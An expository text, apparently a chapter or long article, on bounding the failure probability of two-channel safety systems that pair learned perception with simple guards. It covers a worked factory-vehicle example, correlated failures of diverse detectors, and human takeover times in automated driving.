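Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write a program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) as the probability that it has a fault times the probability that it fails if it does. If the scanner channel has a 1% chance of containing a fault, and would fail on one demand in 100 if it had one, its pfd is 0.0001. The bound uses the more cautious figure of 0.01, because a faulty scanner may fail on the same demands as the camera.

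### The bound for the factory vehicle

In the earlier example, the camera classifier confidently missed 30 people in 10,000 encounters. If the operator catches every miss the classifier refers, the camera channel has $p_A = 0.003$. With a 1% chance that the scanner channel is imperfect, the vehicle's pfd is at most 0.00003.

Suppose instead that the scanner is known to fail on one demand in 1,000 overall, but on a tenth of the demands that the camera channel misses, perhaps because both have trouble detecting people close to the floor. Three of the 30 misses then lead to a failure, so the vehicle's pfd is 0.0003. Multiplying the two pfds would give a figure a hundred times lower.

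| Scanner channel | Vehicle's pfd | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003 | 1 week |
| Fallible, fails on a tenth of the camera's misses | 0.0003 | 2 months |
| 1% chance of being imperfect | At most 0.00003 | At least 1.8 years |
| Fallible, with independence wrongly assumed | 0.000003 | 18 years |

The 1.8 years in the third row is an average over two possibilities. The scanner channel has a 99% chance of having no fault, in which case it always stops the vehicle, and a 1% chance of having one, in which case the vehicle may fail about once a week. Staff at a single factory would soon notice the failures. But if a manufacturer has fitted the same scanner to a thousand vehicles, either all of them have the fault or none does, so a fault would cause failures across the whole fleet in the same period.

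The bound also depends on having no evidence that the scanner channel is imperfect. At the original trip distance of 3 metres, the vehicle hits a person who walks briskly towards it. The channel is therefore known to be imperfect, so $p_B$ is 1 and the bound is no better than the camera channel's own pfd. The 1% becomes plausible only once the designers have increased the distance and closed any other known gap. Littlewood and Rushby say that if the final tests reveal even one failure of the simple channel, the developers can no longer claim it is perfect and must replace it.

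Evidence for a small $p_B$ can include a mathematical proof that the channel meets its safety requirement, close scrutiny of the design, and a long run of tests without a failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for a simple, carefully analysed channel, but admit that nobody has much experience estimating them.

### Doubts about the numbers themselves

Even if the bound is correct, nobody knows the exact values of $p_A$ and $p_B$, and an assessor's beliefs about them may depend on each other. If the camera channel does badly in a test, an assessor may wonder whether the developers understood how people behave in the aisle, and so trust the scanner less too.

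This makes the expected failure rate higher. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that the developers did good work, with $p_A = 0.001$ and $p_B = 0.001$, or poor work, with $p_A = 0.005$ and $p_B = 0.019$. The averages are still 0.003 and 0.01, and their product is 0.00003. But the average of the two products is 0.000048, because the high values occur together.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only good reason for such a link is a problem that could affect both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared part. They give this a probability of its own, $C$, and assume that if the problem exists, the system fails on every demand. The bound becomes

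$$C + (1-C) \times P_A^* \times P_B^*,$$

where $P_A^*$ and $P_B^*$ are the assessor's average estimates of the two parameters, provided that there is no shared problem. In their own example, $C$ is 0.00001, $P_A^*$ is 0.001 and $P_B^*$ is 0.01, which gives about 0.00002.

If the factory's assessor has a shared doubt of 0.0001, the bound for the vehicle is 0.00013, more than four times the product alone. The average time between failures drops from 1.8 years to about five months. Cutting the scanner channel's chance of being imperfect from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the bound only to about 0.0001, so the assessor would do better to look for shared problems. For example, both channels might use the same brakes or rely on the assumption that people in the aisle stand still.

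An assessor can make $C$ only so small. British assessors commonly refuse to accept claims below about 0.0001 or 0.00001 for any system, and the recommended limit for common causes in civil nuclear plants is 0.00001. Littlewood and Rushby think $C$ might plausibly be as low as 0.0000001, but they recommend 0.00001 because the value must also cover any remaining dependence between the assessor's beliefs. With that value, the factory vehicle cannot reach its target of 0.000001 however good its two channels are. The owner would need a different kind of protection, such as keeping people out of the aisle, or a stronger argument about what the channels share.

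Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule to "multiply the claims and add the doubts" avoids the need to estimate $C$. If an assessor is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below 0.003 and 90% confident that $p_B$ is below 0.01, they can be at least 85% confident that the vehicle's pfd is below 0.00003. This holds whatever the dependence between the two beliefs, but it doesn't indicate how high the pfd might be if the remaining 15% doubt is justified.

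In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an assessor is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below 0.00001 and 95% confident in a limit of 0.01 for the other channel. With these beliefs alone, the best bound on the average pfd is about 0.05, because the system might fail every time if the limits are wrong. If the assessor is also certain that the two values are no worse than 0.001 and 0.1, the bound drops to about 0.000005. A reviewer of their paper doubted that assessors who could face legal consequences would commit to such numbers. Zhao and colleagues accept that some will not, and say those assessors should not use this method to make claims about the system's reliability.

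Hardware failures need to be counted separately. Littlewood and Rushby leave them out because engineers understand them better than design faults and because the two expect them to be rarer. This may be reasonable for a nuclear plant, but a factory vehicle has brakes that wear and a scanner that gets knocked. Suppose the scanner is broken on one demand in 1,000, independently of the camera. This adds only $0.003 \times 0.001$, or 0.000003, to the probability of system failure. If the brakes that both channels use fail on one demand in 10,000, that adds the full 0.0001.

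### A channel that is nearly perfect

Running the scanner channel for a long time is a poor way to show that it is perfect, because a channel with no faults and one that fails once in a billion demands look the same in any realistic test. Zhao and colleagues (2017) therefore call a channel quasi-perfect if its pfd is below some very small number $\varepsilon$. For a reactor with two expected demands a year over 50 years, $\varepsilon$ could be 0.0001, which leaves a 99% chance that the channel never fails in the reactor's lifetime.

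Now let $p_B$ be the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect. If it is quasi-perfect, it fails on a fraction of demands no larger than $\varepsilon$. If it is not, the worst assumption is again that it fails whenever A does. Putting the two together gives

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le \varepsilon(1-p_B) + p_A p_B.$$

This is the original bound when $\varepsilon = 0$. The small extra term lets the assessor learn more from testing. In one illustration, where the assessor starts out fairly sure that at least 90% of programs developed in the same way would be perfect, 100,000 tests without a failure reduce the chance of imperfection to no more than 2.8%. Increasing the number of tests to 10 million doesn't improve this figure. With $\varepsilon$ set at one in a million, the same increase reduces the chance that the channel is not quasi-perfect from 2.5% to about 0.0001%.

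These figures come from an invented example. The benefit appears only when the number of tests is well above $1/\varepsilon$. At fifty demands a day, the factory would take more than 500 years to reach 10 million. The method is more useful to a manufacturer that can pool the records of thousands of identical scanners, or run the scanner's software on simulated demands that represent real ones well.

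### Unneeded stops

The bound covers only failures to act. Littlewood and Rushby add the cost of acting unnecessarily and compare the two. For a system with two channels that can each stop it, the expected loss per day is at most

$$c_1 d\,(C + P_A P_B) + c_A F_A + c_B F_B P_{B2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of demands per day and $c_1$ is the cost of missing one. Channel A stops the system unnecessarily at rate $F_A$, and each such stop has cost $c_A$. Channel B does so at rate $F_B$, with cost $c_B$ per stop, but only if it is imperfect in this respect, which has probability $P_{B2}$. A low demand rate reduces the first term but not the other two, because a channel can cause an unneeded stop at any time.

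The factory's scanner stops for pallets and plastic sheets as well as people, so $P_{B2}$ is 1. Suppose it causes three needless one-minute stops an hour, wasting 48 minutes over a 16-hour day. With a shared doubt of 0.0001, the scanner reduces the expected failures to brake for a person from 0.15 a day to 0.0065. It is therefore worth having if one such failure does more harm than losing about 330 minutes of deliveries, as even a minor injury likely would.

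### Monitors that watch a working channel

For aircraft, which cannot just stop, engineers often use a monitored architecture, the override arrangement described earlier in which a simple channel watches a complex one. When the monitor raises an alarm, other systems ignore the complex channel and something else takes over its job. The rate of undetected failures is at most

$$M_1 + F_A \times P_{B1},$$

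where $F_A$ is now the rate at which the complex channel fails dangerously, $P_{B1}$ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting this, and $M_1$ is the failure rate of anything they share, such as sensors. If the complex channel fails once in 100,000 hours and the monitor has one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect, the second term is one failure in 100 million hours.

False alarms are harder to control, because the monitor can cause them by itself. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that if a false alarm is dangerous, the chance that the monitor has a flaw that could cause one may need to be as low as one in a million. They consider one in 1,000 enough if a false alarm does little harm, or if tests also show that false alarms would be rare even in a monitor with such a flaw.

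An incident in February 2005 shows why the choice of safety rule is just as important. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. A fault in the computer that controlled fuel transfer had prevented its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning system was designed to ignore it unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to prevent false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have given an earlier warning with little risk of a false one.

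In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instruments went blank. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the monitor's alarm reset the system that carried the data. The monitor was perfect in the sense that it did exactly what its designers had specified. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong measure for the rule itself, because how well a rule matches the real danger varies between situations. Engineers have to assess that match as a reliability, including when they use "an object is within 3.7 metres" as a sign that a person is in danger.

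### Does a classifier have a stable pfd?

Littlewood and Rushby had conventional software in mind for channel A, but the derivation requires only a probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, regardless of how A was built. The difficulty is that this probability may change.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on the bound, requires the test record behind such a figure to match later use exactly in software version, conditions and mix of inputs. Engineers cannot accept a small mismatch in return for slightly less confidence, because a small change in the input can make software behave quite differently. Classifiers have this problem too, as adversarial examples show, and their owners are likely to retrain them, which changes the software version.

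For a given $p_B$, the bound is proportional to $p_A$. If more people crouch during stocktaking and the camera channel's pfd rises from 0.003 to 0.0075, the bound rises from 0.00003 to 0.000075. Retraining the classifier also affects only $p_A$, as long as the scanner shares no software with it. Apart from any shared problem, the vehicle's pfd would be no worse than 0.01 even if the classifier missed every person, though that is far too high to run the vehicle on.

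The scanner can also help the owner notice a change in the classifier's miss rate. Whenever the scanner stops the vehicle for a person whom the classifier has confidently labelled "no person", the log records a miss that injured nobody. With $p_A$ at 0.003 and fifty demands a day, the owner should see about one a week. If the log suddenly shows ten in a week, the owner knows that the old value of $p_A$ no longer applies. The log does not include people whom both channels missed, so it cannot confirm that the scanner channel is perfect.

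A classifier can have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) even if it always gives the same label to the same image, because which image it receives next is a matter of chance. Some engineers object to giving classifiers a failure probability. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that existing standards set no such targets for software because software fails systematically, not at random, but argues that targets make sense for learned components.

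Successive images may not give a classifier independent chances to detect a person. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses an emergency braking system with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to the component failures that could cause it. Under stated assumptions, it treats each missed image as a random failure with a constant probability. If a classifier missed one image in ten independently, it would miss a person in six successive images only once in a million encounters. But a classifier that does not recognise crouching people may miss the same person in all six. The paper describes such consistent failure as the worst case. For the factory vehicle, it is safer to count whole encounters, as in the figure of 30 misses in 10,000.

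*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) compares the risk of several Simplex designs that include learned components. In one case where components in both layers are faulty, the probability that the fault leads to a system failure falls from $f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2$ to $f_1$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the chances that it spreads along two paths. The first expression assumes that the fault spreads along each path independently, so the size of the improvement depends on that assumption. The design also keeps the learned layer's output out of the safety layer, which removes one way for the two layers to fail together.

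Published work that applies $p_A \times p_B$ to a learned channel is hard to find. The closest is a 2020 paper. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* starts from the reliability required of a two-channel system, in which one channel might be hardware only, and derives the pfd that a neural network in the other channel must achieve. The same reasoning works with Littlewood and Rushby's bound. If the factory could accept a pfd of 0.00005 for the whole vehicle, with a shared doubt of 0.00001 and a 1% chance that the scanner channel is imperfect, the camera channel would need a pfd of 0.004 or better. Engineers can demonstrate that with about 750 representative demands without a failure, or 15 days of operation. A classifier that misses three people in 1,000 would meet the requirement but probably fail this test, so engineers would need a longer test that allows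 a few misses.

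## What if the backup also has to recognise what is in front of it?

The factory's scanner can stop the vehicle for every object because a needless stop in the aisle delays it by only a minute. Suppose the owner extends the route through a doorway with a curtain of plastic strips. The vehicle has to push through the strips, but the scanner treats them as an obstacle and stops it every time. The camera classifier can usually tell the strips from a person, so the owner could make the vehicle ignore the scanner whenever the classifier's label is "curtain". Nothing would then protect a worker whom the classifier mislabels "curtain".

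Bloomfield and Rushby describe this difficulty using two models. A local model represents what is currently around the machine, such as a person 4 metres ahead. A domain model represents how things behave, such as how far the vehicle travels while braking. Engineers can write the domain model from physics and use it to check every command. But if the local model comes from the classifier, a guard can calculate the braking distance correctly and still approve full speed towards a person who is missing from the local model.

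### Guards with and without learned perception

A system is assuredly guarded if its guard uses no learned component for perception or action and engineers can assure the guard by conventional methods. It is unassuredly guarded if the guard depends on a learned component, usually for perception.

The geofence mentioned earlier belongs to the first class. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a learned system may fly an unmanned aircraft, but a conventional navigation system calculates its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft is about to leave its permitted airspace. This backup doesn't have to interpret images, but it enforces only the airspace boundary, so somebody else has to keep cranes and other aircraft out of the permitted airspace.

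A self-driving car belongs to the second class if its guard checks each manoeuvre against the positions of other road users, the road layout and the traffic signs. Most of that information can come only from learned perception. Several published guards, including the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules, check only the car's actions and use the same model of its surroundings as the main driving system, so they offer no protection if perception misses a pedestrian.

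An assured guard may be good enough to count as a possibly perfect channel, in which case the owner's safety argument can use the two-channel bound. Nobody can plausibly claim that a learned guard has no faults, so its owner has to show how often the guard and the main system fail on the same demands.

### Detecting an obstacle without identifying it

One solution is to give the guard its own sensor and a simpler task. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) argues that avoiding a collision does not require knowing what an obstacle is. A path avoids each of the areas $O_1, \dots, O_M$ that obstacles occupy exactly when it avoids their union, so the guard needs only the outline of the occupied space. It may underestimate the distance to an obstacle, which makes the car brake early, but any overestimate must stay within a known limit.

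They apply this to an existing algorithm, Depth Clustering, which uses a lidar with a vertical stack of lasers. In each direction, the lasers produce a column of points. The algorithm starts from the lowest point, which it assumes is on the ground, and measures the slope of the line from each point to the next. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, it marks that point and everything above it as an obstacle.

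Bansal and colleagues can prove that the algorithm detects a vertical obstacle on flat ground if at least two beams hit it. The slope rises from 0 to some angle at the first point on the obstacle, and then to 90 degrees at the second. The two changes add up to 90 degrees, so one of them must be at least 45 degrees. If only one beam hits the obstacle, detection depends on its height and distance. Nobody could write a comparable proof for a neural network that recognises pedestrians.

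The proof holds only if the beams return strongly enough to register, which they may not do from very absorbent or transparent surfaces. The obstacle must also be wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 17 centimetres at 75 metres, so a thin sheet seen edge-on can go undetected. Finally, the air must be clear. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues assume that haze cuts the lidar's range tenfold and dense fog cuts it a hundredfold. The car must be able to stop within the guard's range, which limits its speed. For a car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay, the speed limits for a stationary obstacle are as follows.

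| Air | Lidar range | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75 m | 105 km/h |
| Haze | 7.5 m | 26 km/h |
| Dense fog | 0.75 m | The car should not be moving |

In dense fog, the roof lidar in their example would detect nothing, because its lowest beam reaches the ground 6.7 metres away. The guard therefore also needs a reliable way to determine its current range, a problem they leave to other work. They tested the design in simulation with deliberate perception faults, and assumed that messages between its parts always arrive on time.

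Radar works in some conditions where cameras fail, such as direct sunlight, but it can miss many objects. In *nuScenes*, a public collection of driving data, the test car's radar missed 36% of cars and 78% of pedestrians, according to *TransCAR* (2023). This was partly because the radar was mounted low on the car and had a small vertical field of view, so a different installation might do better. Different types of sensor can also share weaknesses. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes struggle to separate a stationary object from the background, so both may miss the same one.

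None of this gets the factory vehicle through the curtain. Depth Clustering would correctly report an obstacle there, and the vehicle would stop.

### Emergency braking as a guard

Automatic emergency braking is the best-known guard of this kind on the road. A sensor such as radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a fixed control law applies the brakes when a collision is close. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can provide strong assurance for it within a narrow domain, for example "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". But some current systems use learned perception, and a car that relies on one of them has a guard without that assurance.

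Forward collisions are a small part of what can go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite, without percentages, American Automobile Association tests in which the braking systems then on sale were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at junctions. Manufacturers built those systems to a voluntary standard lower than the US requirement due to apply to new cars and light trucks by September 2029, so later systems may do better. A braking system designed for forward collisions still offers little protection against a car arriving from the side, and stopping abruptly can cause a rear-end collision.

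Even a simple braking guard can be hard to get right. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested a golf cart that combined learned object detection with a lidar-based safety monitor. In the laboratory, the cart sometimes received a brake command when the object ahead was at a safe distance, and a single such command forced it to stop completely before it could accelerate again. In other tests it stopped much later than it should have according to the lidar's log, and the project had not yet established why. The forced stops and the lidar's trouble with objects in the camera's blind spot had not shown up in simulation.

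The proposed fix for the needless stops was to require several brake signals in a row, which delays braking. If the factory's scanner takes ten readings a second and must detect an object three times instead of once, the vehicle and a person walking towards it move closer together for another 0.2 seconds. The scanner would then have to trip at 4.4 metres instead of 3.7, and the longer distance would cause more stops.

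### Changing the task

If no assured guard can handle the task, the owner can sometimes change the task. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus, which needs sophisticated perception on a road it shares with cars and pedestrians but not on its own fenced track. The assurance then depends on the fence, which engineers understand well, but the bus can no longer serve streets without a track. The factory's owner can more cheaply replace the plastic strips with a door that opens before the vehicle arrives.

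A less drastic change is to divide the task into micro-ODDs. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, and a micro-ODD is a narrow part of it with its own guard and safety argument. In city traffic, the guard might be forward radar that triggers emergency braking. On a highway, it might be longer-range cameras with non-learned processing that slow the car. Because each guard has to work only in its own conditions, it can act more gently and raise fewer false alarms.

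The factory could treat the doorway as a micro-ODD. Within 2 metres of the strips, the vehicle would slow to 0.3 m/s and rely on a pressure-sensitive bumper instead of the scanner. With the same brakes and delay as before, it would stop about 11 centimetres after touching something, so a soft bumper deeper than that would keep the hard frame from reaching a person.

Something has to select the guard. If the vehicle wrongly switches to the bumper in the main aisle, it could hit someone at 2 m/s with the scanner off. The factory can prevent this with a hard-wired interlock that disables the scanner only at 0.3 m/s or less. A car has no marker on the floor, so its selector would probably need machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby would consider trusting a learned component with the simple task of telling a highway from city traffic, but roadworks on a highway, with people walking between the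 lanes, would be a hard case. The owner also needs a safety argument for every transition between domains and for conditions that match none of them.

### Do two learned channels miss the same things?

When the backup must use learned perception, designers usually try to make it different from the main system by using different sensors, a different network design or different training data. How much this helps depends on how often the two fail together, which researchers can measure at the failure rates of ordinary detectors.

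In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only and a lidar-only neural network on the same driving scenes, which contained 187,544 labelled objects. They counted an object as missed by a detector if none of the detector's boxes overlapped it enough. The last column below is the product of the two miss rates, which is how often both detectors would miss the same object if they failed independently.

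| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

Each sensor finds some objects that the other misses. The camera alone found 16.8% of the traffic cones, and the lidar alone found another 14.3%. But in every row, both detectors missed the same object more often than they would if their misses were independent. Distance explains only part of this excess, which remains within each distance band. The miss rates cannot be used to estimate how often a car would hit something, because they count misses at single moments, misses of distant objects and detections whose boxes are slightly out of place.

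The overlap within 10 metres may look harmless, since 5.2% is less than twice 2.9%. It matters much more when failures are rare. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a beta-binomial model for redundant sensors, which allows for dependence between their errors. For two channels that each fail with probability $p$ and whose failures have correlation $\rho$, it gives

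$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

The figures within 10 metres correspond to a correlation of about 0.16. If two channels with a pfd of 0.001 had the same correlation, both would fail on about 0.00016 of demands. The second channel would reduce failures about sixfold, compared with a thousandfold if the channels failed independently. Nobody knows whether the correlation stays the same for such rare failures. An owner would need evidence of a lower correlation to claim more than a sixfold improvement.

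Using different network designs also helps, again within limits. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared seven detectors on images from a driving simulator and counted both missed objects and false detections as errors. Two versions of YOLO, a popular family of detectors, shared errors on 15.6% of objects, roughly four times the 4% expected if their errors were independent. The best pair, which combined two different designs, shared errors on 7.1%, nearly twice the rate expected under independence. When five different detectors processed the same image, all five made errors on 4.4% of objects, compared with well under 0.1% if their errors were independent.

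Using the same YOLO network on five cameras pointed at the scene was less effective, with 9.7% of errors shared by all five views. These are small tests in one simulated town. Neither they nor the results of Cao and colleagues isolate the effect of training on different data, so a supplier who claims two classifiers are independent only because their training data differ needs to measure that independence.

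Channels can also fail together because of a fault between the sensors and the networks. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives two examples. Software can freeze or delay the data before the system combines them, and an error in a sensor's assumed position can shift its measurements while the sensor still appears healthy. Neither problem shows up in a comparison that uses clean, recorded data.

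Retraining can undo diversity that engineers have already measured. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that classified internet traffic as clean or as an attack. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but of the 170,603 test cases, it now got 784 wrong that it had previously got right. If the factory's camera had been correctly classifying cases that a second learned channel got wrong, an update could make the camera fail on those cases too, even as its average accuracy improved. Bloomfield and colleagues had not observed this on a vehicle, but their results did not rule it out. If the second channel is fallible, the owner therefore has to remeasure both the shared failures and the camera channel's pfd after every update.

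### Crude or unassured?

A car owner therefore has to choose between a simple backup that brakes late and hard, and a learned one that brakes more gently but whose safety nobody can assure.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose layering both, as nuclear plants do. Suppose a car's main system correctly identifies a cardboard box in the road and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard at the last moment. Designers can place a safety system between the two, with its own learned perception and a simpler local model that surrounds every object with a cautious margin. This system would treat the box as a possible hazard and change lanes earlier, so the emergency guard would not have to act.

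The middle layer needs only modest assurance, because the safety claim depends on the emergency guard. If the middle layer misses the box, the car brakes abruptly but still stops. This is a sensible use of a component that usually works well, but the arrangement doesn't help with hazards outside the emergency guard's domain. At a junction, where forward braking offers little protection, a learned middle layer may be the car's only guard.

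The main system must also plan around the guard. A safe manoeuvre can still trigger the emergency brake, so the planner has to predict how the guard will respond and choose something slower or less direct. For example, when the factory vehicle turns a corner at 2 m/s, the scanner may detect a rack 3 metres ahead and stop the vehicle, even though it was about to turn away. If the scanner's trip distance shrinks with speed, the planner can take the corner at 1 m/s, where only objects within 1.8 metres trigger a stop. Without this planning, the vehicle would stop at every corner, and the unnecessary stops would soon lead someone to propose switching the scanner off.

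The planner can use a description of the guard's rules without weakening the guard. Letting the planner send information to the guard is more dangerous. If the planner could make the scanner ignore the rack because a turn is planned, the guard would depend on the system it is supposed to check. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want designers to develop all the layers together so that they don't trigger one another needlessly, but to keep the differences that the safety argument depends on.

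### How much does a last-second guard need to understand?

A stronger argument for simple guards is that, although accidents have many causes, a car can do little in the last second except brake or swerve. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a guard, or a small set of them, might therefore be enough even without interpreting the scene, provided engineers can show that the guards will always select and perform an appropriate response.

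That condition is easiest to meet when braking is the right response to any obstacle. It holds for the factory vehicle in the aisle, where the scanner covers the whole stopping distance and a stationary vehicle harms nobody. It also holds fairly well for a slow shuttle, or for a car approaching a stopped lorry in clear weather with enough room behind it.

Swerving requires more knowledge, since the guard must establish that the next lane is empty and will stay empty. Deciding whether something beside the road is about to enter it also requires more knowledge. A post and a child may have the same outline in a lidar scan, but only the child can step off the kerb. A guard that cannot classify objects can handle this by assuming that everything might move into the car's path, but then the car must drive very slowly past every post.

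At a junction, braking can leave the car in the path of crossing traffic. Cars can also cause harm without a collision. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews, and a guard that stops the car for every obstruction would not prevent that.

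## Can a human take over in time?

A person can usually tell a post from a child, which a guard that only measures distance cannot do, so a human is an appealing backup for cases that neither the classifier nor the guard can handle. But the vehicle keeps moving while the person thinks, which makes the task more urgent than reviewing a rejected image after the vehicle has stopped. The human helps only if the whole response is complete before somebody gets hurt.

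### Where the seconds go

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) breaks a driver's response into stages: perceiving a signal, working out what it means, selecting a response, moving hands and feet to the controls, and acting. The vehicle then needs time to respond. The factory's remote operator goes through much the same stages, and the 8 seconds from alert to decision might divide as follows, again with illustrative numbers.

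| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Noticing the alert | 2 s |
| Understanding the image | 4 s |
| Deciding what to do | 2 s |
| Pressing the stop button | 0.7 s |
| Signal delay and braking | 1.3 s |
| Total | 10 s |

The formula for the scanner's trip distance also works for the operator. The delay before braking is 9 seconds instead of 0.3, and at 2 m/s the vehicle covers 18 metres in that time. It needs another metre to brake, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 16 metres in the full 10 seconds. The alert would therefore have to come when the person is 35 metres away, compared with 3.7 metres for the scanner. If somebody appears at 3.7 metres, the scanner stops the vehicle in 1.3 seconds, before the operator has noticed the alert. Training cannot close this gap, because even an operator who understood the image and decided instantly would need about 13 metres.

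An operator who looks after several vehicles may also be busy with another one. Suppose a fleet sends 240 alerts an hour, at random times, and each takes 8 seconds to handle. The operator is then busy 53% of the time, so more than half the alerts have to wait, and the average wait over all alerts is about 4.6 seconds. Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems*, consider this problem for rescue drones that ask a human for help when their vision model becomes unreliable. They propose ranking the alerts and letting the remaining drones act autonomously until the operator is free. They limit the approach mainly to tasks in which people have time to react, and it may be acceptable for a drone searching a river. A factory vehicle should stop and wait for the operator instead, because it would otherwise act on the same classifier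 output that triggered the alert.

### How long drivers take

Most of the evidence on takeovers comes from driving. With partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed while the driver constantly watches the road. With conditional automation (Level 3), the driver may do something else but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. The takeover time runs from the request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. The time budget runs from the same moment until the automation reaches its limit, which may be a collision or the end of the lane markings.

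Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out what causes the differences, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
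| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each rest on five or fewer studies. The first row reflects drivers' tendency to use extra time when they have it, so a slow takeover doesn't always mean that the driver couldn't have taken over faster.

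Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long drivers took to resume control without time pressure. In their simulator, 26 drivers either monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the system asked them to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were slower and less consistent when they had been reading. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) says designers should plan for the whole range of times instead of the average.

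Accidents come from the slow end of the range of takeover times. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) warns that the averages in its meta-analysis conceal individuals who took much longer. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports an experiment by Li and colleagues in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for data with a long tail of high values, about one driver in 12 would need more than 7 seconds, and one in 80 more than 10. All but one in 1,000 would respond within 14 seconds, but these times cover only the first touch of the controls. The experiment was not urgent, so the same drivers might react faster in an emergency.

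### How much warning drivers get

Experimenters often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over. The eleven studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate recommend time budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, the recommended budget is 6.00 seconds longer than the takeover time, which averages 2.65 seconds. These averages are of limited use because a study can only recommend a budget near those it tested. Five of the eleven studies tested just two budgets, and all five favoured the longer one.

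A request to take over can come too early, because drivers may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes get worse when the warning is longer than necessary. They would prefer the car to predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer. The car would have to make that prediction reliably before issuing the request, but the time drivers needed varied more than tenfold among Eriksson and Stanton's 26 participants.

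The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires a car to give an unresponsive driver at least 10 seconds before it starts a stopping manoeuvre, except in an emergency. Partially automated (Level 2) cars can give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two such cars in situations that their lane keeping could not handle. One car asked its driver to take over 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Drivers of Level 2 cars have to watch the road anyway, so the request is not their main protection, but a driver who relied on it would have about a fifth of the average takeover time.

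### After the hands are back on the wheel

Drivers don't regain good control of the car as soon as they touch the controls. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed the steering of 37 drivers in a simulator after the automation switched off. The drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to settle into a steady lane position, whether the automation had switched off on a fixed schedule or because they had been looking away.

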